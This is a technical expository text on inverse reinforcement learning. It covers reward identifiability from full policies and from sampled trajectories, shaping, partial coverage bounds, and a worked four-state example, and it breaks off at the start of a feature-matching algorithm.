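# Inverse reinforcement learning from sampled trajectories

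## What a fully known policy reveals about its reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is inferring the reward an agent pursues from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward, a number for each situation the agent can be in, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. A labour economist faces the inverse problem when she watches workers choose between job offers and wants to know what they value. So does an engineer who records expert drivers and wants a reward from which a car could learn. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) gives both examples.

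Ng and Russell (2000) gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted the reward, and not merely a copy of the behaviour, both to model how humans and animals learn and to build agents that succeed in a given domain. They thought a reward often describes behaviour far more briefly than a list of actions does.

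Ng and Russell's central theorem is about an observer who knows the agent's whole policy, meaning what the agent would do in every situation, including situations it never meets. Nobody knows that much about a real driver; an observer has only a handful of recorded runs. Ng and Russell called this the more realistic case and gave a separate algorithm for it. To see what is lost by applying the theorem to a few runs, we first need to know what the whole policy would reveal about the reward, which is less than one might expect.

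### Environment, policy and value

An *environment* is a Markov decision process without its reward. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A *policy* π gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, s0, a0, s1, a1 and so on, recorded while an agent follows a policy. The *expert* is the agent whose behaviour the observer sees, whether or not it performs well.

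A reward R assigns a number to each state, or to each pair of a state and an action. Rewards that arrive t steps from now count for γ^t of their face value. The *value* V(s) of a state under a policy is the expected discounted total from s onwards, and the *Q-value* Q(s,a) is the same total for an agent that takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. If the agent receives R(s) for being in s, then

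Q(s,a) = R(s) + γE[V(s′)],

where s′ is the next state after taking a in s. For a policy that picks one action per state, V(s) is the Q-value of the action it picks.

A policy is *optimal* if in every state it takes only actions with the highest Q-value that any policy could achieve there. This is stricter than requiring the greatest possible expected return. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that a policy can earn that return and still choose badly in states that it visits with probability zero.

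A *compatible reward* is one under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, and the *feasible set* is the set of all compatible rewards. *Identification* concerns what could be learned about the reward from unlimited data of a given kind. This section assumes that the observer knows the policy perfectly, and leaves aside how closely a finite sample approaches that limit.

### Ng and Russell's theorem

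Suppose there are finitely many states, the reward depends on the state alone, and the expert picks a single action in each state. Write R as a column with one number per state. For each action a, let P_a be the matrix whose row for state s lists the probabilities of the next state after taking a in s. Let P_π be the matrix whose row for s comes from whichever action the policy picks there. In the form in which Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theorem, π is optimal for R exactly when

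(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a,

where the inequality has to hold in every row, which means at every state.

This inequality is easiest to read from the right. The inverse (I − γP_π)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, equals the infinite sum I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, so its row for s gives the expected discounted number of visits to each state by an expert who starts in s. Multiplying the inverse by R gives the column of values V. Then P_πV is the expert's expected value one step later if it follows its policy, and P_aV is the expected value if it takes a once and then returns to its policy. Multiplied by γ, the left-hand side is what the expert would lose by that single deviation. The policy is optimal if and only if no single deviation in any state increases the expected return.

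Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition using the fact that the reward of the present state cancels, since the agent receives it whatever it does next. Amin and Singh use a slightly different convention, in which the agent collects R(s) on arriving in s, so P_a(I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the Q-value itself. The inequality is the same under either convention.

Every row of the condition is a linear inequality in R, with coefficients computed from the environment and the policy. The feasible set is therefore convex, so any weighted average of two compatible rewards is also compatible.

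The set of rewards consistent with a policy always includes the all-zero reward. When R = 0, the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0 for any environment and any policy. Any other constant reward is also in the set, because it gives all states equal value, so no deviation from the policy can lower the agent's expected return. Amin and Singh point out that an indifferent agent may therefore behave exactly like an agent with real preferences, so an algorithm that always recognised indifference would misjudge some agents that do have preferences. For this reason, they don't require an algorithm to identify the constant reward correctly.

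### Four states

Suppose there are four states and γ = 0.5. From s0 the agent can go to s1 or s2, and from s2 it can go to s1 or s3. Both s1 and s3 are absorbing, so the agent stays there forever once it arrives. It receives x for each period in s1, y for each period in s2 and z for each period in s3. The reward in s0 doesn't affect the agent's choices, because the agent collects it once at the start of every run.

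Let the expert choose s1 from both s0 and s2. Staying in s1 for ever is worth x + x/2 + x/4 + …, which is 2x, and staying in s3 is worth 2z. An agent in s2 collects y and then moves to s1, so the value of s2 is y + ½·2x = y + x. The theorem now gives one inequality for each state in which there is a choice:

- at s2, going to s1 must be at least as good as going to s3: 2x ≥ 2z, so x ≥ z;
- at s0, going to s1 must be at least as good as going to s2: 2x ≥ x + y, so x ≥ y.

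If x, y and z each lie between 0 and 1, the candidate rewards fill a unit cube. The policy is compatible with those in which x is the largest, which by symmetry make up one third of the cube. Knowing the policy completely therefore rules out two thirds of the candidates, but it doesn't determine whether y exceeds z, or by how much x exceeds either of them, which could be anything from just above 0 to 1.

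Ng and Russell knew the feasible set was large, and proposed choosing the reward in it that most sharply separates the expert's policy from the alternatives. Here the sum of the two margins is (x − y) + (2x − 2z), which is greatest at x = 1, y = z = 0. This convention is reasonable, but the expert's behaviour does not favour (1, 0, 0) over (1, 0.9, 0.8), and the two rewards lead to very different predictions of what the expert would do if s1 became unavailable.

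### An expert with graded preferences

The trouble lies partly in the kind of expert. An exactly optimal agent takes the better action every time, whether it is better by a little or by a lot, so the observer learns the sign of each difference in Q-value and nothing about its size. Much of the modern literature assumes a *soft-optimal* expert instead. This expert maximises expected discounted reward plus, in each period, a bonus of λ times the entropy of its choice, where entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions and λ > 0 sets how much that spread is worth. The solution is

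π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ), with V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ),

where the sum runs over the actions, the logarithm is natural, and V and Q now include the entropy bonuses still to come. Better actions are more probable, and none has probability zero. Kang proves that the model coincides, once one fixes the scale of the noise, with one that economists use under the name of dynamic discrete choice, in which the agent maximises exactly but receives at each step a private random bonus for every action. From recorded choices alone nobody could tell the two apart.

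For such an expert the odds between two actions are informative. Taking logarithms,

λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b),

so exact probabilities give the size of the difference, provided one knows λ.

In the four-state example, suppose the soft-optimal expert goes to s1 with probability 4/5 from s2 and with probability 2/3 from s0. The odds at s2 are four to one, and the two Q-values there differ by ½(2x − 2z), so x − z = λ log 4. For the choice at s0, the entropy bonus the expert would collect in s2 raises the value of s2 from x + y to x + y + λ log(5/4). The odds of two to one at s0 then give λ log 2 = ½(x − y − λ log(5/4)), or x − y = λ log 5. The rewards consistent with this policy form a line, since x can be anything and y and z follow from it, whereas the deterministic expert left a solid third of the cube. The two equations also imply that z is larger than y, although the expert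 never compares them directly.

### What remains free

That result owes a good deal to the assumption that rewards belong to states. If the reward may depend on the action as well, the feasible set is much larger, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe it completely. The rewards compatible with a soft-optimal policy π are

R(s,a) = f(s) + λ log π(a|s) − γE[f(s′)],

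one for every function f of the state. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, state the same formula for continuous state spaces.

For the proof, suppose first that R is compatible. Then λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) = R(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s), and rearranging gives the formula with f = V. Conversely, suppose R is defined by the formula for any f. Then R(s,a) + γE[f(s′)] = f(s) + λ log π(a|s). Substituting this for Q in the equation for V gives f(s), because the probabilities π(a|s) sum to one, so f satisfies the equation that defines the soft value. That equation has only one bounded solution, so f is the value function and π is the corresponding policy.

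The function f is thus the expert's value function, and the policy does not constrain it at all. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that choice probabilities depend only on differences between the Q-values of actions in the same state, so adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state leaves the probabilities there unchanged. Cao and colleagues also note that with n states and k actions, a reward has nk entries, while the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. This leaves n unknowns, the values of f.

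The table shows two members of the family for the four-state expert, with λ = 1. In the first, the reward depends on the expert's state, with x = log 5, y = 0 and z = log(5/4). The second comes from setting f = 0 everywhere.

| State and move | Probability | Reward attached to states | Reward with f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0, to s1 | 2/3 | 0 | −0.41 |
| s0, to s2 | 1/3 | 0 | −1.10 |
| s2, to s1 | 4/5 | 0 | −0.22 |
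| s2, to s3 | 1/5 | 0 | −1.61 |
| s1, stay | 1 | 1.61 | 0 |
| s3, stay | 1 | 0.22 | 0 |

An agent with the second reward is indifferent between being in s1 and being in s3. It only dislikes some moves more than others, and it never needs to look ahead. Yet it chooses each move with exactly the same probability as the agent that wants to reach s1. Cao and colleagues note that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly assume this kind of short-sighted expert.

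Any two rewards in the family differ by f(s) − γE[f(s′)] for some f. This is a case of *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999 for exactly optimal agents. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition from s to s′, where the potential Φ is a function of the state. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s0), because the γΦ(s1) added at the first step is subtracted at the second, and so on. The agent cannot influence −Φ(s0). *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that, conversely, if two rewards give every possible run the same return, they differ only by shaping with a potential that is zero at the starting states and by changes to transitions that can never occur.

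Shaping accounts for all of the ambiguity in the reward when the expert is soft-optimal in a fixed environment, but not when the expert is exactly optimal. The third of the cube in the earlier example contains rewards such as (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.9, 0.8), which have the same best actions even though no potential transforms one into the other.

Restricting rewards to functions of the state helps more in some environments than in others. Kang states that the policy determines such a reward up to a constant if and only if only constant potentials produce a shaping term that is the same for all actions in each state. This condition fails in the four-state example, but only because of s0. The expert leaves s0 at once and never returns, so changing the reward at s0 doesn't affect any of the expert's choices.

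### Units, and questions for another experiment

Some of this ambiguity doesn't matter. Amin and Singh call two rewards on the same states equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with those states, and they prove that αR + c is equivalent to R for every α > 0 and every constant c. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) on four states are equivalent. They call this ambiguity *representational* unidentifiability, and it can be removed by a convention such as scaling rewards so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. They call the remaining ambiguity *experimental* unidentifiability, in which two rewards can both explain the behaviour in one environment but predict different behaviour in another.

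For example, an agent in a grid maze may always take a shortest path to a square x. Square x may be the only rewarding square, or another square y may be rewarding too, but less so, with the agent passing through it whenever a shortest path to x allows. The agent's behavior in this maze is consistent with both explanations. If the experimenter then moves the walls so that x is eleven steps away and y only four, and the agent now heads for y, this shows that y is rewarding too.

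The distinction clarifies the four-state example, leaving aside the irrelevant s0. Putting the deterministic expert's rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 forces x = 1 and makes either y or z equal to 0. This reduces the solid third of the cube to two line segments, (1, y, 0) and (1, 0, z), together with the constant reward. The rest of the variation was only a matter of units. Finding the right point on the segments requires experiments, and the expert's choice between staying in s2 and staying in s3 would at least identify the segment. For the soft-optimal expert with state rewards, the same convention leaves the single point (1, 0, 0.14), which can be found without knowing λ.

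*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of work on travel behaviour, sets out when a reward can be rescaled or shifted by a constant without changing the agent's choices. Rescaling the reward of a soft-optimal expert preserves its choices only if λ changes in proportion. Adding a constant to the reward at every step is safe only if the agent cannot affect how long a run lasts. For example, if a traveller receives a small reward for every minute of a journey that ends on arrival, slow routes become more attractive.

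A constant f only adds a constant to the reward, which is a matter of convention. If the reward depends only on the state and action, observing the agent in a second, sufficiently different environment can determine the rest of f, and so the reward up to a constant, as Cao and colleagues show. Suppose the experimenter swaps the destinations of the two moves at s2. An agent that wants to be in s1 will now prefer the other move, choosing it with probability 4/5, while an agent that merely dislikes certain moves will choose as before and end up mostly in s3. If the reward may also depend on the next state, changing the transitions alone reveals nothing about f, because shaping written in terms of s′ adjusts to the new destinations. Skalse and Abate accordingly find that the ambiguity is harmless as long as the inferred reward is used in the environment where it was inferred, but that this guarantee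 does not extend to a new environment.

### From the policy to the recordings

The analysis so far assumes that π is known exactly and that the model of how π arises from R is correct. With recorded trajectories, these assumptions can fail in three ways, each of which needs a different remedy.

Recorded runs may never reach some states and actions. The deterministic expert that starts in s0 goes to s1 and stays there. Every recording of it would be identical, and none would show its choice at s2, which is the only source of the inequality x ≥ z. A soft-optimal expert eventually tries every action, but only in the states its environment lets it reach. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore states that a soft-optimal expert's reward can be identified only up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes on events that have probability zero under the expert's policy.

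Sampling noise is different because more data reduces it. Cao and colleagues estimate π(a|s) by the share of visits to s in which the expert took a. This share converges to the true probability if s keeps recurring, but it can be far off in a small sample. If the four-state expert passes through s2 five times and goes to s1 on three of them, the estimate of x − z is λ log 1.5, or 0.41λ, but the true value is 1.39λ. If the expert went to s1 all five times, the estimate would be infinite.

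The observer may also have the wrong model of the expert. Inferring rewards from odds is valid only if the expert is soft-optimal with the λ and γ that the observer assumes, and more recordings cannot correct a mistake in those assumptions. Skalse and Abate show that even a slightly wrong discount factor can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. For example, if an observer of the four-state expert knew the probability 4/5 exactly but assumed that γ was 0.9 when it was 0.5, the observer's estimate of x − z would be one ninth of the true value.

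## What stays hidden when some states are never visited

The deterministic expert in the four-state example never reaches s2, so recordings of it don't show what it would choose there. An expert's *support* is the set of states that its policy reaches with positive probability. A state outside the support never appears in the expert's data, however much is collected.

### The partial policy behind a run

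Amin and Singh's theory of the full policy has a counterpart for trajectories that miss some states. A trajectory T records an action for each state in which the observer saw the expert act. Amin and Singh call this set of states D(T) and treat the recorded actions as a *partial policy* on it. A *completion* is any full policy that takes the recorded actions on D(T) and any actions elsewhere. A reward is compatible with the trajectory if at least one completion is optimal for that reward in the sense of Ng and Russell's theorem.

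The definition assumes that the expert would act optimally for its reward in the unvisited states, but not which actions it would take. To test a candidate reward, the observer can compute the optimal Q-values under it and check that each recorded action has the highest Q-value in its state. If so, a completion exists, because the observer can fill in a best action for each unvisited state. The check applies to each recorded action separately, so a reward is compatible with several runs from the same environment if it is compatible with each run.

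### One run through the four states

In the earlier example, s0 leads to s1 or s2, and s2 leads to s1 or s3. States s1 and s3 are absorbing. The rewards in s1, s2 and s3 are x, y and z, and γ = 0.5. Suppose the observer knows the environment and sees the run s0, s1, s1, s1 and so on.

Staying in s1 is worth 2x. An agent in s2 collects y and then moves to whichever of s1 and s3 is better, which adds half of 2x or half of 2z, so s2 is worth y + max(x, z). The expert was right to choose s1 at s0 if 2x is at least that much, or

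y ≤ 2x − max(x, z).

When x ≥ z, the condition reduces to y ≤ x, which gives the same rewards that the full policy allowed, one third of the unit cube. When z > x, the condition is y ≤ 2x − z, which adds rewards that the full policy ruled out. For given x and z, y can range from 0 to 2x − z. Integrating that length over z from x to the smaller of 2x and 1, and then over x from 0 to 1, gives 1/12. The compatible share of the cube therefore rises from 1/3 to 5/12.

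One of the new rewards is (0.6, 0.1, 0.8). Under it, s3 has the highest reward, but reaching s3 takes two steps and passes through s2, which has a low reward. Going straight to s1 is worth 1.2 on arrival and going to s2 only 0.9, so an agent with this reward produces exactly the recorded run. Now suppose the true reward is (0.6, 0.1, 0.2), and somebody uses the wrong reward to plan for an agent that starts in s2. The agent goes to s3 and earns 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 in true value, which is 0.4 less than the 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 it would have earned by going to s1. In general, the loss from this mistake is x − z at the true rewards, which can be as much as 1.

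Some unvisited states hide no information from the observer. When s3 is in the environment, the run hides the expert's decision at s2. If we remove s3, s2 leads only to s1, so the expert has no decision to make there. The run still never visits s2, but it gives the same single condition as the full policy, y ≤ x.

### When the compatible set is convex

When the policy is fully known, the feasible set is convex. When only a trajectory is known, a reward is feasible if it makes some completion of the policy optimal. The feasible set is then a union of convex sets, one for each completion, and such a union is usually not convex. The set found above, which fills 5/12 of the cube, is nevertheless convex because of a property of the run.

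Suppose that the recorded actions never lead out of the visited states: from each state in D(T), the recorded action leads with certainty to states in D(T). Write V_E(s) for the value of following the expert from a visited state s. It is a discounted sum of rewards in visited states, with coefficients that do not depend on the reward, so V_E is linear in R. The best value that any policy could achieve from s, V*(s), is the largest of many such sums, one for each policy, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. The reward is compatible exactly when

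V*(s) ≤ V_E(s) for every visited state s,

because this means that no alternative, including one that wanders off into unvisited states and behaves perfectly there, beats what the expert did. If two rewards satisfy the inequality, so does any weighted average of them. The right-hand side for the average is the average of the two right-hand sides, and the left-hand side is at most the average of the two left-hand sides.

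In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) prove the same point in a different way, for a deterministic expert whose support the observer knows. They count a reward as compatible if the expert's policy earns the greatest possible expected return, regardless of what it does outside the support. They show that the set of compatible rewards is the union, over all completions, of the rewards that make the completion optimal everywhere. They also show that this set is an intersection of linear conditions, which require each expert action to be at least as good as every deviation, whichever completion the agent follows after deviating. In the four-state example, the completion that goes from s2 to s1 gives y ≤ x and the completion that goes to s3 gives y ≤ 2x − z. Together, these form the condition found above.

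Because the set is convex, an observer can search it by linear programming without listing the completions, whose number grows exponentially with the number of unvisited states. The observer only needs to add one unknown v(s) for each state and two kinds of constraint. The first, v(s) ≥ R(s) + γE[v(s′)] for every action in every state, forces v to be at least V*. The second sets v(s) = V_E(s) in the visited states. All of these constraints are linear in R and v together.

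The argument fails if a recorded action leads to a state where the observer has not seen the expert act. Suppose the expert goes from s0 to s2 and the recording stops there. The recorded choice is optimal if y + max(x, z) ≥ 2x. The convex function max(x, z) is now on the larger side of the inequality, and the set of rewards that satisfy it is not convex. The rewards (0.4, 0.5, 0) and (0.4, 0, 0.9) both satisfy it. Under the first, the expert went to s2 for the reward there, and under the second, it was on its way to s3. Their average, (0.4, 0.25, 0.45), fails because 0.25 + 0.45 is less than 0.8. One more recorded step would show what the expert did next and make the set convex again. An action with several possible outcomes causes the same problem if the recordings contain only some of them. The problem goes away with enough full-length runs, because the visited states then make up the whole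 support, which the expert by definition never leaves.

In the trajectory version of their maze experiment, Amin and Singh did not take the union. They filled in the unvisited states with an arbitrary completion and used the ordinary feasible set for the resulting policy. This set is only part of the one they had defined, and it may not contain the true reward. For example, if the completion goes from s2 to s3, rewards must satisfy z ≥ x, which excludes the true reward (0.6, 0.1, 0.2) even though that reward is consistent with the recorded run.

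### When the observer does not know the dynamics either

So far the observer has known where every action leads. Often it has to learn this from recordings too, and then it doesn't know where actions lead in unvisited states or what the expert would do there. To judge whether the expert was right to go to s1, the observer has to know what the other move at s0 would have led to. The expert never makes that move, so the expert's own recordings don't show what follows it.

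Lazzati and colleagues study this situation, which they call *offline* because the observer cannot ask for more runs than it is given. Each run lasts H steps, and both the reward and the transition probabilities may change between steps. The observer has runs of a deterministic expert and a second data set, used to estimate the dynamics, with runs of a *behavioural policy* that may try actions the expert avoids. The main assumption is that the behavioural policy takes each of the expert's actions with positive probability in the states the expert reaches. The expert's own policy satisfies this, so the setting includes the case where only expert data is available.

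More runs do not make it possible to estimate the set of compatible rewards if the behavioural policy also leaves gaps. The proof compares two environments that differ only in the outcome of one action that the behavioural policy never takes. The recordings have the same distribution in both, but the sets of compatible rewards differ because the unseen action is a more attractive deviation in one environment than in the other. To come close to the right set with probability above one half in both environments, a method would have to give two different answers to the same data, each more than half the time, which is impossible. The theorem shows that the set cannot be estimated whenever the behavioural policy misses a state that some other policy could reach, even if the observer knows the expert's policy completely.

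If no policy can reach a state, missing it does no harm, because none of the conditions depend on the expert's action or the dynamics there.

### Two sets that bracket the true one

If the data can't determine the true set of compatible rewards, the observer can still bound it. Lazzati and colleagues consider every transition model that agrees with the true one everywhere the behavioural policy visits. The *sub-feasible set* contains the rewards compatible under all of these models, and the *super-feasible set* contains those compatible under at least one. Because the true model is one of them, the true set includes the whole sub-feasible set and lies within the super-feasible set.

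No method could tighten these bounds using the same kind of data. A reward outside the sub-feasible set fails in some environment that would have produced identical recordings, so no method could certify it. By the same reasoning, no method could reject a reward inside the super-feasible set.

The definitions apply unchanged to the discounted four-state example. The observer knows that there are four states, that the only move in s1 is to stay, and that no move leads back to s0, but relies on recordings for everything else. The table gives the bracket for three amounts of data, with the share of the unit cube in parentheses.

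| Moves in the recordings | Compatible under every possible environment | Compatible under at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Only the expert's: s0 to s1, then staying | x ≥ y and x ≥ z (1/3) | every reward (1) |
| Also s0 to s2, and s2 to s1 | y ≤ x and y + z ≤ 2x (5/12) | y ≤ x (1/2) |
| All moves | y ≤ x and y + z ≤ 2x (5/12) | y ≤ x and y + z ≤ 2x (5/12) |

From the expert's runs alone, the observer cannot rule out any reward, because the other move at s0 might also lead to s1, leaving the expert no real choice. To be certain of a reward, the observer must allow for the possibility that the other move leads to s2 or s3 and that the agent could stay there forever. This gives the same third of the cube as the full policy did, but for unrelated reasons. A few excursions through s2 narrow the bracket considerably, even without a visit to s3. The lower set, which contains the rewards the observer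 can be certain of, is then already the true one, because s3 is the most tempting place the unrecorded move at s2 could lead.

In this example the reward depends only on the state. Lazzati and colleagues also let it depend on the action, and they prove a result for that case under the heading "A Bitter Lesson". If all the data come from a deterministic expert, every reward in the sub-feasible set gives the expert's action at least as much reward as any other action in the same state. This is because one environment consistent with the data has the other action leading to the same next states as the expert's, with the same probabilities. The two actions then differ only in their immediate reward, so the reward for the expert's action can't be lower.

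Suppose a driver pays a toll to use a fast road, and nobody has recorded a trip on the free road. A reward with a cost for the toll and none for the free road may well be the true one, but it cannot be in the sub-feasible set, because the free road might be just as fast. Any reward that the observer can be sure of treats the toll road as the immediately better choice. A planner differs from a creature of habit in giving up something now for something later, so inference that admits only such rewards is little better than *behavioural cloning*, which copies the expert's actions without inferring a reward. A reward that gives 0 for the expert's action and −1 for any other is always available, but it makes the expert optimal in any environment without explaining the expert's behaviour.

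Some exploration can fix this. If the observer knows the transition probabilities of one alternative action, and they differ from those of the expert's action, then the sub-feasible set contains a reward function that gives the alternative a higher immediate reward. Records of the free road would be enough for the set to include some reward functions in which the toll is costly.

The result also depends on how "compatible" is defined. Under the stricter definition that Metelli and colleagues proposed in 2021, the expert must be optimal in every state at every step, including states it never reaches. Lazzati and colleagues work out the corresponding lower set and find that the rewards in it are nearly trivial. If the behavioural policy misses at least one state at every step, then from the second step on, every surely compatible reward gives the same amount to all of the expert's recorded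 actions and to every action in the missed states, and at most that amount to the other actions. The observer does not know the expert's action in a missed state, so the reward must make every action optimal there, whatever it leads to. That is possible only if all the states an action might lead to have the same value. Requiring optimality only in the states the expert visits avoids this restriction.

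### Estimating the bracket from a finite sample

The bracket describes what unlimited data would give. Lazzati and colleagues first estimate it with a straightforward algorithm named IRLO. The algorithm uses the expert's runs to list the visited states and the action taken in each, and the behavioural runs to list the visited state-action pairs and how often each outcome followed. It then treats these estimates as exact and applies the definitions of the two sets. To test a candidate reward, it works backwards from the last step, calculating the highest and lowest Q-values that any permitted transition model could produce.

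If the observed frequencies are treated as exact, sampling error can put an incompatible reward into the estimated lower set or drop a compatible one from the estimated upper set. A second, pessimistic algorithm, PIRLO, instead uses a region of transition models around those frequencies, wide enough to contain the true model with high probability. Its lower set contains only rewards that are compatible under every model in the region, and its upper set contains every reward that is compatible under at least one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true set of compatible rewards then lies between the two estimates, even when the sample is small. An empty lower set and an upper set containing every reward would also satisfy this guarantee, so it is useful only with a bound on how quickly the estimates approach the true lower and upper sets.

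Testing a reward exactly against the whole region is a hard optimisation problem, because the expert's action and the deviation must be evaluated under the same transition model. PIRLO allows a different model for each. For the lower set, it compares the worst-case value of the expert's action with the best-case value of the deviation, and for the upper set it does the reverse. This makes the lower set somewhat smaller and the upper set somewhat larger than necessary, so the guarantee still holds. The test runs in time of order HS²A log S for S states and A actions.

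PIRLO can check rewards from other sources, including those chosen by other inverse reinforcement learning algorithms. It sorts each proposed reward into one of three groups: almost certainly compatible, almost certainly incompatible, or undecided given the data. Lazzati and colleagues applied it to highway driving data, using rewards that a person can interpret.

The sample bounds show where coverage enters. Let ρ_E be the smallest positive probability with which the expert visits any state at any given step. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of expert runs required is

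log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − ρ_E)).

The number of runs needed does not depend on the desired accuracy ε, because the expert is deterministic and observing it once in a state reveals its action there. The runs only have to include every state in the support at least once. If the expert visits a state in one run out of a hundred, the probability that n runs all miss it is 0.99^n, which first falls below 1 per cent at n = 459.

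The dynamics are random, so the behavioural data have to do more. Let Z be the number of combinations of state, action and step that the behavioural policy can reach, S_max the largest number of states it can reach at one step, and ρ_b the smallest positive probability with which it visits any combination. IRLO requires a number of behavioural runs of order

(H³Z log(1/δ)/ε²)(log(1/δ) + S_max) + log(1/δ)/log(1/(1 − ρ_b)),

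where ε is the permitted distance between the estimated and the true bracket, with errors weighted by how often the behavioural policy visits the place where they occur. PIRLO needs a further

(H⁶ log(1/δ)/(ρ_bE ε²))(log(1/δ) + S_max),

where ρ_bE is the smallest probability with which the behavioural policy visits any state-action pair on the expert's own path. It is therefore not enough for the exploratory data to contain the expert's path now and then. With H = 10, Z = 1,000 and ρ_bE = 0.01, the further term is a hundred times the first, before constants. Whether pessimism really has to cost this much is open, because Lazzati and colleagues prove no lower bounds.

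These bounds limit the error in estimating the bracket, not its width. When the behavioural policy is the expert's own, the bound for IRLO improves because it no longer depends on the number of actions, but the bracket is then at its widest and the bitter lesson applies. Exploration makes the bracket harder to estimate but narrower, and so more informative.

The terms in ρ_E and ρ_b also show that a sample of ordinary size can't distinguish a state the policy never reaches from one it reaches once in a million runs. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that the observer might treat every combination with a visiting probability below some threshold as unreachable. This widens the bracket, and the number of runs needed then depends on the threshold instead of the rarest event.

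Sorting rewards into compatible and incompatible is crude when many remain undecided. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) instead measure how far the expert's expected return falls short of the best possible return under a given reward. When coverage is partial, this shortfall depends on unsampled dynamics, so they use its best and worst cases. For example, with the reward (0.6, 0.1, 0.8), zero reward in s0 and only the expert's runs as data, the expert earns 0.6 from s0. The unrecorded move might lead directly to s3, where the agent could have earned 0.8, so the shortfall is between 0 and 0.2, which is more informative than calling the reward undecided. Their bound on the number of runs for the dynamics is of order H⁴ log(1/δ)(S + log(1/δ))/(ε²d_min), where d_min is again a smallest visiting probability, so rarely visited states still increase the bound.

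### Same start, new start, new dynamics

How much the hidden part matters depends on what the reward is for. Suppose an agent uses the reward (0.6, 0.1, 0.8) in the same environment and starts where the expert started. It goes from s0 to s1, as the expert did, and stays there, so the error about s3 has no effect. Lazzati and colleagues justify their definition on the grounds that an agent that behaves like the expert on the expert's support never reaches the states where the two would differ.

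A compatible reward makes the expert's policy optimal, but other policies may be optimal too. The all-zero reward is the extreme case, because it makes every policy optimal. The problem is less obvious with the reward (0.6, 0.4, 0.8), which makes s1 and s2 equally attractive from s0. An agent that breaks the tie by choosing s2 goes on to s3, and if the true reward is (0.6, 0.1, 0.2), it earns 0.15 from s0 instead of 0.6. So the hidden part of the reward is harmless in the original conditions only if the inferred reward makes the expert's actions strictly better than the alternatives or the agent breaks ties in the expert's favour.

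Data from near the expert's path may be enough to reproduce its behaviour under the original conditions. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (2023) presents a maximum-likelihood method that learns the dynamics from separate transition data. The method's performance guarantee requires enough data only on each state-action pair that the expert visits. This is consistent with the impossibility result above because the aim is to find a reward that explains the expert's recorded behaviour well, not every reward that could.

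A new starting state removes this protection at once, as in the earlier case where the agent started in s2 and lost 0.4. New dynamics remove it to the extent that they lead the agent into hidden states. Suppose the move from s0 to s1 now slips with probability 0.1 and lands in s2. An agent with the reward (0.6, 0.1, 0.8) still chooses that move, and if it lands in s2, it continues to s3. Its expected loss, measured from s0, is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.02. If the way to s1 is blocked and the agent must go through s2, the loss is 0.2. More recordings of the expert in the old environment would not have reduced either loss.

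People often want a reward rather than a copy of the policy because they expect conditions to change, so this limitation matters. One way around it is to pool recordings of several agents that pursue different rewards in the same environment, as Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) do in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the rewards have low rank, which means that each agent's reward is a weighted combination of a few shared components. An agent then need not visit every state, as long as others do. They report finite-sample guarantees, and experiments in which the method recovered rewards both on and off each agent's support and lost less in new environments than the baselines did. The extra information comes from the low-rank assumption. If an agent has a liking for s3 that none of the shared components captures, and it never goes near s3, you could not tell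 from its own recordings that the assumption was wrong.

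## Matching an expert's average behaviour from sampled trajectories

A single expert, unlike the agents that Tran and colleagues pooled, has no others to borrow from, but a related assumption can link its own states to each other. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of k known *features*,

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s),

where each φ is a number anyone can compute from the state, such as 1 if the car is in the right-hand lane and 0 otherwise. The observer then has k weights to find instead of one reward per state, and a weight learned in visited states applies wherever the same feature appears. Ng and Russell relied on this in the last of the three algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which is for an expert known only through recorded runs.

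### A growing list of rivals

The observer can't apply Ng and Russell's theorem here, because building its matrices requires knowing the expert's action in every state. But the observer can use the recordings to estimate the expert's value from the starting state under any candidate weights. For each run, the observer adds up the discounted values of a feature, φ(s0) + γφ(s1) + γ²φ(s2) + …, and then averages the totals over the runs. This average estimates the *feature expectation*, the expected discounted total of that feature under the expert's policy. The column vector μ_E contains all k feature expectations. Because expectations are linear, the expert's value under weights w is w·μ_E, the sum of each weight times its feature's expected total, so one pass through the recordings is enough to evaluate the expert under every reward in the class.

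The algorithm compares that value with the values of rival policies, which the observer runs in a simulator. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* sets out the loop:

1. Start the list of rivals with one random policy, and estimate its feature expectations by averaging over simulated runs.
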